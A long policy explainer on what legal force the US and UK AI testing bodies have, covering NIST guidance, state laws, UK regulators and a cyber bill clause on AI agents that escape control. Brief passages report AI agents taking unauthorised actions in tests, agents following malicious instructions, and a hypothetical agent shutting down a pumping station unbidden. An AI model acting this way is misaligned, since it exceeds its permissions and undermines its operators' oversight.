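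Unnamed officials of both governments confirmed the request, but its effect on Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. Consistent with that, the company's launch announcement mentioned coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners. But at around the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either American agencies had already finished with that model, or the government applied its policy less uniformly than the official claimed.

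The National Cyber Director cannot order a company to withhold a model, but Anthropic had reason to take the request seriously. In June the US government had imposed export restrictions that cut off foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. AISI is part of a foreign government, so similar restrictions could make it illegal for an American company to share a model with the institute, and no British minister could waive them.

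On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, so developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, and Reuters did not report whether AISI had since received Mythos 5.1.

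Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, predicted more episodes like this one and called it "unserious" for Britain to rely on AISI beyond the next two years. The October reversal counts against his prediction, but AISI still depends on decisions made in Washington. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, pointed out that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, so withholding models from it could reduce total testing. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and called for compulsory tests.

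### Why developers usually agree

The best-documented reason developers cooperate is that they get useful security work. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and combined them with another technique in an attack that succeeded about half the time. The companies that published these accounts benefit from looking responsible and chose which findings to publish. But the accounts describe specific flaws and repairs, and both governments endorsed them, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

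Developers also say governments have knowledge they lack, especially about national security. This is plausible, since an intelligence agency may know which attacks hostile states are planning, and the centre's agreements allow testing in classified settings. Outsiders cannot check how much the companies learn in those settings. Most published findings concern weaknesses in software and filters, which private specialists also look for. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards alone.

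Cooperation may help a company shape future rules. OpenAI argues that working directly with its systems helps governments develop sound technical practices, and a company would prefer practices that suit its own methods. A company may also hope that successful voluntary testing will make legislators less inclined to require it. The public evidence does not show how much either motive influences companies' decisions.

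OpenAI also says outside testing builds trust in its products. It may do so among large customers such as banks, but neither company has published evidence that government testing won it any business.

In the United States, government pressure became a stronger explanation for developers' cooperation during 2026. Anthropic offered the government wider early access while trying to end the June export restrictions, according to ITPro. In July CNBC reported that officials were dictating which organisations could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the CNBC report. On 9 October the president's new AI task force said developers "must" report security incidents,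 but Reuters named no law under which a company could be punished for failing to report them.

AISI has no comparable pressure behind it. Its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in August, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra, so embarrassing findings do not always end cooperation. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a year after praising AISI's work. If it did so because of the White House's request, the benefits of British testing did not outweigh that request.

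## What force do their guidelines have, and which American laws make them compulsory?

NIST's AI guidelines and AISI's reports are not binding by themselves. A NIST document becomes compulsory when a contract or another law requires someone to follow it, and any penalty comes from that contract or law. American defence contractors, for example, have had to follow NIST's computer-security guidance since the end of 2017. No comparable requirement yet covers the safety of advanced AI models. State AI laws come closest, but they mostly reward a company for following a recognised standard or require it to explain how it uses such standards.

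### The AI Risk Management Framework

The best-known document is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress ordered in its 2020 AI law. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays could put someone in charge of it (govern), work out how it might miss a tumour (map), test it on scans from the hospital's own patients (measure), and decide when a radiologist must check its answer (manage).

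NIST describes the framework as "intended to be voluntary". The framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation decides how much risk to accept. Two developers could follow every step, find that their models give hackers the same amount of help, and reach opposite decisions about release.

NIST mostly gives its advice with the word "should". For example, organizations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" where their industry has no established guidelines. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" marks a requirement for meeting the standard.

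Even the word "shall" creates no legal duty in guidelines like these. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, use it often, and NIST explains that it marks what an organisation must do to conform to the publication. An online shop that never promised to conform can ignore those requirements. In a statute, "shall" usually does create a duty for the person or agency that is the subject of the sentence.

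Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it, according to its *AI RMF 1.0* page. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In slides for its advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work.

### The AI 800 series and the November 2026 draft

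AI 800-1, the first paper in the AI 800 series from NIST's testing centre, comes closest to a safety manual for developers. It advises companies that build large general-purpose models on managing the risk of deliberate misuse. Comments on the second draft were due by March 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page. A year later, NIST's slides on the centre's guidelines listed AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not 800-1, so the draft may have stalled.

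AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre said it wanted to encourage the "voluntary adoption" of consistent practices, and promised more "voluntary guidelines" for other kinds of evaluation. The draft covers choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results, in that order. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy AI and outside testing firms.

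The next two papers are narrower. AI 800-3, which the centre announced in NIST's *New Report*, applies statistical models to benchmark results. This matters because a small difference in scores, such as 60 tasks solved out of 100 against 64, could easily be chance. AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI systems after release. The centre was also planning guidelines on the security of AI agents and on preventing "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model.

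The draft of 24 November 2026, on measuring uplift, is numbered differently, as SP 2400-801. NIST used the same series that month for NIST (2026), a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so SP 2400 seems to be the new series for documents that use the term "super intelligence". "SP" stands for Special Publication, a label that NIST also puts on much of its computer-security guidance and that gives a document no legal force.

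Researchers commonly measure uplift by giving one group an AI system and another group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then setting both the same task. If 45% of the AI group succeed and 30% of the other group do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. NIST is taking comments on its draft until 22 February 2027. The final version could help developers produce figures that outsiders can compare.

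### Why public comment does not turn guidance into a regulation

NIST consults widely on its guidelines. For the risk framework, it issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Its draft on benchmarks also drew responses from specialists. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, presents its researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

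An American agency making a regulation also asks for comments, but the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to publish the proposal, cite its legal authority, consider the comments, and explain the final rule. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. When NIST's centre asked for comments on AI 800-2, it said it did not plan to publish them.

In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown*, the Supreme Court held that an agency's rule has the force of law only if Congress granted the power to make it and the agency followed the required procedure. Congress has not given NIST the power to tell developers how to test their models, so a developer could ignore NIST's uplift draft even if the agency published it in the Federal Register, answered every comment and printed the final text in the Code of Federal Regulations.

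Guidance can influence people well before it is final. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that includes NIST's centre and AISI, published advice on automated evaluations. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) links to NIST's draft of AI 800-2. The link spreads NIST's ideas but adds no legal force, because the network's advice does not bind its members either.

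### What AISI publishes, and whether it certifies models

AISI does not certify any model as safe. It calls itself a "research organisation" on its own page, and its founding paper ruled out pass/fail tests. British law also has no general definition of a safe AI model that AISI could use for certification.

AISI's test reports show what a model could do under specific conditions. Mythos Preview's score on AISI's simulated network attack, for example, did not settle whether Anthropic should release the model. Even if AISI's testers spend two weeks attacking a model's safeguards and fail, a more patient attacker might succeed, and a change to the model could open a new weakness.

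AISI's papers on methods are advice that other laboratories can copy, adapt or reject. Its software can carry legal terms. AISI released its evaluation tool, Inspect, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence also disclaims any warranty, so a bank that chose a model because of a faulty Inspect test would find it hard to recover its losses from AISI.

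Anyone can run Inspect without telling AISI, and the results belong to whoever ran the test. A developer whose model scores high can say that it used AISI's software, but it cannot truthfully say that AISI tested or approved the model.

### A bad result is pressure, not a penalty

In September 2025 NIST's centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. A bank that read this might choose another supplier, and an insurer might charge more to cover a company that used DeepSeek. The evaluation carried no fine or sales ban. If a government department later banned DeepSeek from its computers, the ban would need its own legal authority.

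In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), a US federal appeals court refused to review an Environmental Protection Agency report because it had no direct legal consequences. The agency had reported in 1993 that second-hand smoke causes cancer, and many employers and local governments restricted smoking. Tobacco companies and growers sued, but the harm to the industry came from others who chose to act on the report.

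A developer that objected to one of the centre's reports would probably face the same difficulty, because it would have no penalty to appeal against and a court might decline to consider whether the science was right. This gives the centre considerable freedom to criticise, provided it respects confidentiality and the government lets it publish.

In practice, American developers have less to fear from publication than Chinese ones. According to NIST's March 2026 slides, the centre's agreements with leading companies provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results", so a company that cooperates can learn about a weakness in private. The centre has no such arrangement with the makers of the Chinese open-weight models it downloads. In June, the White House reportedly told the centre to pause public reports, which further reduced the pressure on American companies.

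### From NIST guidance to a defence contractor's liability

The clearest example of a NIST document that became binding is SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. Such information might include drawings of an aircraft part on a manufacturer's computers. The document acquires its force in five steps:

1. *NIST writes the guidance.* Revision 2 contains 110 security requirements. One, for example, calls for users to prove their identity with more than a password when they log in over a network. NIST wrote them for agencies to use in contracts, and publication alone placed no duty on any company.

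2. *The Defense Department writes a contract clause.* Its purchasing rules, known as DFARS, contain a clause numbered 252.204-7012. Under the clause, a contractor must apply SP 800-171 to its own systems that hold protected defence information. The department has statutory power to set terms for what it buys, which NIST lacks.

3. *A company signs.* Officials put the clause in nearly all defence contracts except those solely for standard commercial products. The company could refuse and lose the business. Once it signs, it must meet the security requirements, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the information.

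4. *The company shows that it complies.* Contractors score themselves against the 110 requirements and send the score to the department. Since November 2025 the department has also been phasing in a certification programme, which makes many of them bring in an outside assessor.

5. *A company that fails faces liability.* The department can end the contract or claim damages for breach. If the company knowingly misled the government about its security in order to get paid, the False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees who expose the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the proceeds.

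MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, went through all five. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104 out of 110. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was minus 142. Scores can be negative because the method subtracts several points for each important requirement a company has not met. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

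NIST wrote the list of requirements, and the Defense Department and the Justice Department made them compulsory. NIST did not inspect the company, sue it or receive the money.

The contract also determines which version applies, normally the one in effect when the department invites bids. In May 2024, days before NIST published revision 3, the department told its officials to keep using revision 2, so NIST's changes did not alter what contractors had to do. NIST has also drafted new versions of SP 800-172, a companion with tougher requirements. Those too bind a contractor only if its contract includes them.

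An AI developer that signs a contract with this clause must secure the computers that hold the department's information, but it does not have to test whether its public chatbot could help someone grow a pathogen. The department can also buy AI through "other transactions", which need not include the clause. The department used one for its June 2025 agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million.

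Congress has started to extend the same method to AI. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, drawing on NIST's cybersecurity publications, and to put them into its contracting rules. Those requirements could, for example, oblige a supplier to protect its model's weights from theft. They would still apply only to companies that sell to the department, and NIST's compulsory standards for federal computer systems are similarly limited.

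### Lawsuits, advertising and prosecutors

Guidance can also affect a company that has no government contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become "a de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and people who sue.

The most likely lawsuit is a negligence claim, which depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the model's developer. The hospital's lawyers could show the jury NIST's advice on managing misuse and ask why the developer ignored it. The developer might answer that the advice was only a draft, or that its own method was better, and the jury could accept either answer.

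A developer that followed NIST's advice could still lose in court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could decide that a careful developer should have done more than NIST recommended.

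A developer that falsely advertises that it follows NIST's framework could also face action from the Federal Trade Commission, because the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A competitor that never mentioned the framework would not face this risk, even if its testing was worse.

On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors on how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI, and officials highlighted independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). A company under investigation might use NIST's methods to show that its tests were serious. The guidance does not make it an offence to skip those methods, because prosecutors can only bring charges for crimes defined in existing statutes.

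### What state laws do with the standards

States can legislate on AI unless federal law prevents them, and several have passed laws that refer to NIST or to "national standards" in general. These laws differ in how much they require of a company.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Standard it refers to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | NIST's profile on generative AI, or another recognised framework | Rewards compliance with part of a legal defence |
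| Colorado, 2024 AI Act | Repealed before it took effect | NIST's risk framework, among others | Would have commanded some companies to take it into account, and rewarded compliance |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | National and international standards | Commands large developers to explain how they use them |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | National and international standards | Commands large developers to explain how they use them |

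**Texas** gives a defence only to companies that discover the violation themselves, in one of several ways. This makes the defence narrower than a safe harbour for companies that follow NIST's framework, which is how it is often described. A company that finds the violation through an internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI, a supplement to the main framework, or with another recognised framework. If it finds the violation through red-teaming, it does not need to comply with NIST's profile.

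The defence will also matter less often than its fame suggests, because most of the Act's prohibitions on private companies cover only intentional conduct, such as building a system to encourage people to commit crimes. A developer that released a carelessly tested model would usually have broken none of them. A company that commits a violation it cannot put right faces a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for each one.

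The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so if NIST revises the profile, the conditions of the defence change without a vote in the Texas legislature. The Defense Department kept more control over its contracts by holding contractors to revision 2 of SP 800-171.

**Colorado** went furthest towards making NIST's framework compulsory, but replaced its law before it took effect. The 2024 Act covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have required companies using such systems to run a risk-management programme that took account of NIST's framework or a similar one. A company that found and fixed a violation would have had a defence if it otherwise complied with the framework. After business groups objected, the legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May. The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027,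 mainly requires companies to tell people when automated systems affect such decisions and to give them a way to challenge the result. It drops both the risk-management programme and the defence based on NIST's framework.

**California's** SB 53 applies its main requirements to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These are the companies that matter most to the two testing bodies. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. NIST's documents would probably count among these.

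A developer could satisfy this duty by explaining that it uses few outside standards. But SB 53 also requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If a company wrote in its framework that it tests every model in line with AI 800-2 and then stopped doing so, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Such a promise would make NIST's voluntary advice legally binding on the company, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague.

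SB 53 can also make federal guidance compulsory through its rules on reporting serious safety incidents. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's rules, but if it does, it breaks state law by failing to meet the document's standards. If NIST published suitable guidance on reporting incidents, California could give it legal force without any action by Congress.

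**New York** moved towards California's approach. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Like California's law, the amended version requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their use of national standards. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

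State attorneys general bring the cases under these laws. None of the laws gives NIST a role in enforcement, and NIST may not know that a company has cited its work.

### Could federal law displace the state laws?

Congress can override ("pre-empt") state law, but a president cannot do so alone. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order did not cancel any state law. To strike one down, a judge would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

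In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have pre-empted some state laws. Transformer reported that they had not yet introduced it, and that most Democrats thought its pre-emption clause was too broad, which had "all but killed" its chances in that Congress. The same month, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed that Congress write the main ideas of the California and New York laws, and of a similar Illinois measure, into federal law and then pre-empt the states.

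The effect of any pre-emption on NIST's guidelines would depend heavily on its form. Under OpenAI's plan, large developers might still have to explain how they use national standards, but to a federal authority. If Congress pre-empted the state laws and did not replace them, a developer could withdraw its published promises to follow NIST's advice without breaking any state AI law.

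## Which UK authorities can compel AI developers, and what does the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill add?

The Information Commissioner can force an AI company to hand over information, but only to protect personal data. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can do so only to protect online safety, and the ministers who review takeovers can do so only to protect national security in business deals. None of them can order a developer to submit a model for general safety testing, and AISI has none of their powers.

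The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament in late November 2026, would add a way to investigate incidents in which an organisation may have lost control of an AI agent. The bill focuses on companies that run essential services. It would probably apply to a model's developer only if the developer supplied one of those companies or ran a regulated service itself.

### The Information Commissioner and personal data

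The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, which applies to organisations that handle information about identifiable people. This includes most developers of language models, because the web pages they use for training contain names and private details, and users type in more. Under a 2025 Act, a board called the Information Commission takes over the Commissioner's role and powers.

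Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can send a company an *assessment notice*, which orders it to let officials check whether it is obeying the law. The Commissioner does not have to suspect a breach. The notice can require the company to admit officials to its offices, show them documents, let them watch how it processes personal data and make staff available for interview. A company that refuses can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although it can appeal to a tribunal.

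In October 2023 the Commissioner used the 2018 Act to send the social media company Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, warning that it might have to stop offering its My AI chatbot in Britain. The Commissioner thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, especially children's. Snap redid the assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

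An assessment notice can deal only with data protection. Officials could use one to ask a developer where its training data came from, or to check whether its model repeats people's home addresses. A developer would have good grounds to appeal against a notice that demanded a test of whether its model could help someone design a pathogen, because that is not a data protection question.

The law can apply to foreign companies. In October 2025 a British appeal tribunal ruled that it could cover Clearview AI, an American firm that had collected photos of people from the web and sold face searches to foreign police forces.

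### Ofcom and online services

Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act 2023 come closer to compulsory testing. The Act covers search engines, sites that publish pornography, and services on which users can see each other's posts. Ofcom can demand any information it needs for its work under the Act. It can also make a regulated service run a test that Ofcom specifies and let officials watch remotely, in real time, how its algorithms perform. Ofcom can fine a company that breaks these duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and the company's managers can be prosecuted for some failures to answer demands for information.

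Ofcom can use these powers only over services that fall within the Act, and some chatbots do not. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, where users had got the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. The following month Ofcom said it could not investigate how Grok's separate app created such images, because of how the Act treats chatbots. MPs had been pressing the government on the same problem, and a minister confirmed that officials were checking for loopholes, according to a debate reproduced on Parallel Parliament. In February the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

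If that loophole were closed, Ofcom could check whether a chatbot produces illegal images or encourages children to harm themselves, but it would not have a general power to test frontier models. Ofcom would have little basis for demanding an unreleased model, because such a model is not yet a service that anyone in Britain uses.

Ofcom has also had trouble enforcing its demands abroad. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in a US court. A large AI developer with offices and customers in London has more to lose by ignoring a British regulator, but one with neither might also refuse to comply.

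### Ministers and takeovers

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine deals that give someone control or influence over a company, or over an asset such as technology. Buyers must notify the government before they take more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of work in AI. A minister can also call in a deal for review when notification wasn't required.

As part of this work, a minister can send an *information notice* that demands documents or answers from the buyer, the company or anyone else who has them. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. If a foreign fund planned to buy 30% of a British AI developer, for example, the minister could ask the developer what its models can do and who has access to their weights.

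The minister can then block the deal or attach conditions. The first deal that a minister blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a licence that would have let a Chinese company use the University of Manchester's technology for cameras that process their own images. A condition could conceivably require a developer to let AISI test its models after a sale, if the minister judged this necessary and proportionate for national security. That may be the nearest thing to a compulsory AISI test in current law, but the minister could impose it only if the developer's ownership or control changed, or if it sold or licensed its technology.

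### What these bodies can share with AISI

AISI may advise all three. A regulator can ask another part of government to explain how a model works, provided the regulator makes the final decision itself. It is harder for a regulator to show AISI information that a company was compelled to hand over, because the law limits what each body may pass on.

The Commissioner's staff commit an offence if they disclose a company's confidential information without lawful authority. They have that authority when the disclosure is necessary for the Commissioner's own work. They could therefore show AISI a developer's technical papers to find out whether a model memorises personal data, but not merely because AISI wanted to know about the model's hacking capabilities. Similarly, Ofcom can share information about a business without consent only for purposes listed in law, including its own functions.

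The takeover law permits more information sharing. It allows ministers to pass information to other public authorities to protect national security, and much of AISI's work on cyberattacks and biological weapons would fit that purpose. If the ministers reviewing a sale obtained a developer's safety-test results, AISI could probably read them, but it could not decide what information to demand or when.

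### What the cyber bill changes

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would update regulations from 2018. These require operators of essential services, such as water, energy, transport and health care, to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. They also cover search engines, online marketplaces and cloud companies. A different regulator enforces them in each sector, and its inspectors can already enter premises, copy documents, and carry out tests or tell the company to do so.

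The bill would extend these rules to large data centres, companies that control the electricity use of many smart appliances, and medium and large firms that manage other organisations' IT, a minister told the Lords in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. It would also give Ofcom a much larger role in cyber regulation, according to a question to Ofcom's representative in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2026). Raconteur's *New cyber security and resilience bill sets sights on ransomware* reports that the Information Commissioner would get stronger powers to gather information about cyber risks. As introduced, the bill would raise the maximum fine from £17 million to 4% of worldwide turnover, where that is higher.

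The bill would also let a minister give orders to a regulated company when a cyber threat endangers national security. For instance, a minister might tell an electricity company to disconnect software that foreign hackers had taken over. Such an order would normally go to the company that uses the software rather than its developer.

The bill contained nothing specific about AI agents when the government introduced it in November 2025, but that changed late in its passage. On 12 October 2026, the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could deal with loss of control over AI, including how organisations might report near misses. The Cabinet Office warned the same day that an incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for. The government put forward an amendment on 19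 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Lords agreed to the new clause on 26 October.

### How the AI agent clause would work

The new clause would let ministers make regulations that could provide for inspections, tests and penalties. It would not by itself entitle anyone to inspect an AI company. Ministers would have to consult and then get Parliament's approval before making the regulations.

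The trigger is an incident that may stem from a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. For example, a water company might use an agent to schedule its pumps, and the agent might shut down a pumping station without being told to. Engineers could need weeks to work out whether the agent, a faulty sensor or an intruder caused the shutdown. Investigators could start before then, because the incident only has to be one that *may* stem from a loss of control.

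They might then want the agent's logs, the company's instructions to it, and a chance to run it again under the same conditions. The 2018 regulations may not be enough for this, because they deal with events that harm the security of computer systems. An agent that misuses access its owner deliberately gave it does not look much like a break-in, and the company could argue that its security had worked as intended. A specific power to require the logs, the instructions and a re-run would avoid that argument.

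Ministers would also have to settle the main definitions in the regulations, and these would affect which systems are covered. A broad definition of "AI agent" might include a program that automatically sorts a hospital's appointment requests, while a narrow one might cover only systems that plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

"Loss of control" raises a similar problem. If a criminal tells an AI agent to attack a hospital and it obeys, the hospital suffers a serious incident, but on an ordinary reading nobody has lost control of the agent. The power would therefore not apply unless the regulations provided otherwise.

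The power would also come too late to stop a dangerous release, because the clause would have no effect until something went wrong. A developer could still launch a model that AISI had never seen. When the government announced its plans on 12 October, Narayan told AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but this was legally only a request.

### Which AI companies could it reach?

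Descriptions of the clause's scope differ widely. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the news site UnHerd, Smith (2026) argues that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. She writes that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a "critical supplier". The government's factsheet on the clause describes a narrower scope, centred on the operators that the bill regulates.

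The bill's rules on critical suppliers explain much of the difference. A regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier, and so bring it under regulation, if the company:

- supplies goods or services directly to an operator of an essential service, or to certain digital companies
- relies on computer systems to do so
- could, if those systems failed, disrupt the service badly enough to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life.

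The word "directly" excludes many AI developers. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment in the Lords committee to cover suppliers that reach an operator through "one or more intermediaries". They explained in their note on the amendment, in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, that it would let regulators look beyond immediate contractual suppliers, which implies that the bill did not already do so.

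The table shows how these rules apply to a developer, depending on its connection with a British water company, assuming Parliament keeps the word "directly".

| What the developer does | Could the bill reach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the water company an agent that runs on the developer's own servers | Yes, if a regulator designates it | It is a direct supplier, and a failure of its servers could disrupt the water supply |
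| Sells its model to a cloud company, which sells it on to the water company | Probably not as a critical supplier | The direct supplier is the cloud company |
| Publishes an open-weight model, which the water company downloads and runs | Probably not | The water company does not rely on the developer's computer systems |
| Owns a large data centre in Britain | Yes, for the data centre | The bill treats large data centres as essential services |
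| Offers a chatbot to the public and supplies no essential service | Probably not | A regulator would have to show that the chatbot counts as a cloud service |

Smith is therefore right that the bill could apply to a foreign developer. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the companies it newly regulates do not have to be established in the UK if they provide their services there. The 2018 regulations already cover Google and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, as cloud companies. Her example of a company that builds on an open-weight model is much less convincing, because the model's developer may not know the company exists.

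Regulators must also decide on designation separately for each supplier. To cover an AI developer, a regulator would have to identify an operator that relied on it and explain why a failure would be serious. An operator's use of a chatbot to draft letters would not be enough. The developer's size matters less. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), one MP argued that what a company provides can create a risk to the whole economy, whatever its size. A small firm whose agent balanced the load on the electricity grid would be a better candidate than a large developer whose chatbot drafted the grid operator's letters.

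The factsheet's account fits the structure of the bill better than Smith's does. Ministers could still widen the power a little through definitions in the regulations. But a rule that covered every developer of powerful models, whether or not an essential service depended on them, would probably go beyond the Act and be open to challenge in court.

### Where AISI might come in

The government intends its own experts to review these incidents. AISI is an obvious source of those experts because it already helps plan the state's response, but the October announcements gave it no role under the bill.

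AISI staff could take part even if the statute did not name AISI, because a minister or regulator who held the power could enlist them. The 2018 regulations, for example, let a regulator appoint someone else to carry out an inspection. If the new regulations copied that arrangement, an AISI scientist could use the regulator's legal powers to test a water company's AI agent, but only until the inspection ended.

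AISI could also see evidence companies do not currently volunteer. Information about a real failure might help it design better tests for other models, if the regulations let it keep and reuse that information. Telecompaper reports that the government plans to allow information to be shared abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That alliance includes the United States, so American agencies might obtain an American developer's answers to a British regulator.

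### Objections from both directions

Smith's main complaint is that the government introduced the clause too late for proper scrutiny, and the dates support her. According to UK Parliament's list of stages, MPs finished their detailed work on the bill on 16 June. That was four months before the clause existed. The Lords had a week between the clause's publication and their debate on it, and MPs could consider it only when the bill came back with the Lords' changes.

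She also worries that regulation will delay British access to the best models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Those figures predate the clause, and because its power applies after an incident, developers would not have to wait for permission to launch. A developer might still refuse to sell agents to British hospitals and utilities to avoid designation. Those organisations would then have fewer tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems, which is part of Smith's concern.

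In November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called the bill's scope "limited" and urged ministers to widen it (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The bill does not cover most of the public sector, so if a council's AI agent wrongly cancelled thousands of housing payments, the new power would probably not apply, even though this might do more harm than a brief failure at a pumping station.

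### Has the bill become law?

The bill had not become law by 28 November 2026, when Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described it as still going through Parliament.

The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments four days earlier. MPs voted by 260 to 98 to reject one of them, Amendment 108, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). All but two of the votes to reject it came from Labour, the governing party, so Amendment 108 was almost certainly not the government's own clause on AI agents. It may have been one of the two changes the Lords had made against the government's wishes in October. One called for regular reviews of whether the law was working, and the other for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security.

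If the two Houses disagree on a bill, it goes back and forth between them until they agree on the text. After Royal Assent, ministers would still have to consult on the AI regulations, draft them and put them to a vote. Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them, and the Commons has not rejected any since 1979. Until the regulations take effect, an inspector who suspects that an agent has escaped its owner's control must rely on the 2018 rules. Those rules give the inspector no right to question a developer whose only connection with the incident is that it made the model.

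## What would it take to give either body binding powers?

Neither body can gain the power to compel developers without new legislation, from Congress for CAISI and from Parliament for AISI. People debating such laws often conflate three changes that a legislature can make separately: writing a testing body into statute, making it independent of ministers, and creating a power to compel. Only the last affects a developer that refuses a request.

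### Statute, independence and compulsion

| Change | What it would alter | Existing example | Could a developer still refuse a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | A minister could no longer close the body or rewrite its purpose alone | NIST | Yes |
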